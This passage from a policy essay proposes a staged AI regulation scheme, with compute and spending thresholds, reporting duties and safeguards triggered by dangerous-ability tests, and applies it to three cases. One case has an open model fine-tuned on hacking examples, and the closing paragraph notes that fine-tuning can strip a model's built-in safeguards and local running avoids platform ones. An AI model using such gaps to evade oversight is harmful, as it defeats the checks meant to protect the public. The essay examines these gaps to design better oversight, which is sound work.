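| Find candidates | One user has 800 H100-equivalents or more | Chip sales, a register of clusters, cloud records | State what the chips are for |
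| Require a report | A planned model above 10^25 FLOP, or more than $100 million a year spent on frontier research | Developer's records, checked against its chips and accounts | Notify before training, secure the test environment, run ability tests |
| Require safeguards | A model reaches a set mark on a dangerous-ability test | Independent testers with full access | Protect the weights, block misuse, restrict internal use |

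A cluster of 800 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year, so the cluster size in the first row is consistent with the compute threshold in the second. Meeting either condition in the second row is enough, which closes the loophole in SB 27. The duty to secure the test environment also belongs in the second row, because the Hugging Face break-in happened before anyone had a test result to act on. Pretraining loss would be a poor trigger for the safeguards themselves, but it would be useful in the reports, where an unexpectedly low figure could prompt more thorough testing.

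The duties also match the quality of the evidence. Most large clusters do harmless work, so the owner of a flagged site should have to do no more than fill out a form.

Each stage also adds a chance of missing a dangerous project. If each stage caught 90% of the dangerous projects that reached it, all three together would catch only about 73%. Regulators therefore need ways to bring a model straight into testing, for example after an incident, a tip from an employee or a surprising public result. If those routes caught half of the projects that the stages missed, the total would rise to about 86%.

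### Three cases

Suppose a leading laboratory plans an efficient frontier model that will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. Anthropic's disclosure suggests this has already happened with many Claude models. The staged system would easily identify the laboratory by its chips, and both the compute and the spending tests would require a report. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the run in under 12 days, so the laboratory and its testers would have to agree beforehand on how to test the model. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a similar model would need only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The compute test would then miss it, but the spending test would still cover the laboratory.

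A national weather service with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so the first stage would correctly flag its cluster as able to train a large model. The service would reply that it runs physical simulations, which involve no training, and trains some much smaller forecasting models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading weather model of 2023, on 32 of its AI chips in about four weeks. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the reporting threshold. The service would have no further duties unless it trained something much larger or rented the cluster to somebody who did, whereas a ban on clusters of this size would have stopped its forecasts.

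**A small fine-tuned model.** Somebody downloads Qwen3-32B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of hacking examples. By the usual formula, this takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 13 hours on one H100. The project uses too few chips to trigger the first stage and too little compute or money to trigger the second, so nobody tests the model.

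California's definition also counts the original training, but that would not help here because Qwen3-32B took only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the state's threshold. The European guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original compute. For Qwen3-32B, a third is about 100,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning.

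It is better to act before the original developer releases the weights. Testers could fine-tune the model for harmful tasks and judge it by the result, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. The test would have to apply to open models trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. A regulator in California or Brussels may also have little influence over a developer abroad that releases its weights online.

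After a model is released, the remaining controls are mostly outside it. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, while safeguards on the platform that runs it can survive. Someone who runs the model on a gaming card at home avoids the platform's safeguards too. Governments would then have to protect the likely targets by getting software companies to fix flaws faster and making sure that firms selling synthetic DNA check what their customers order.
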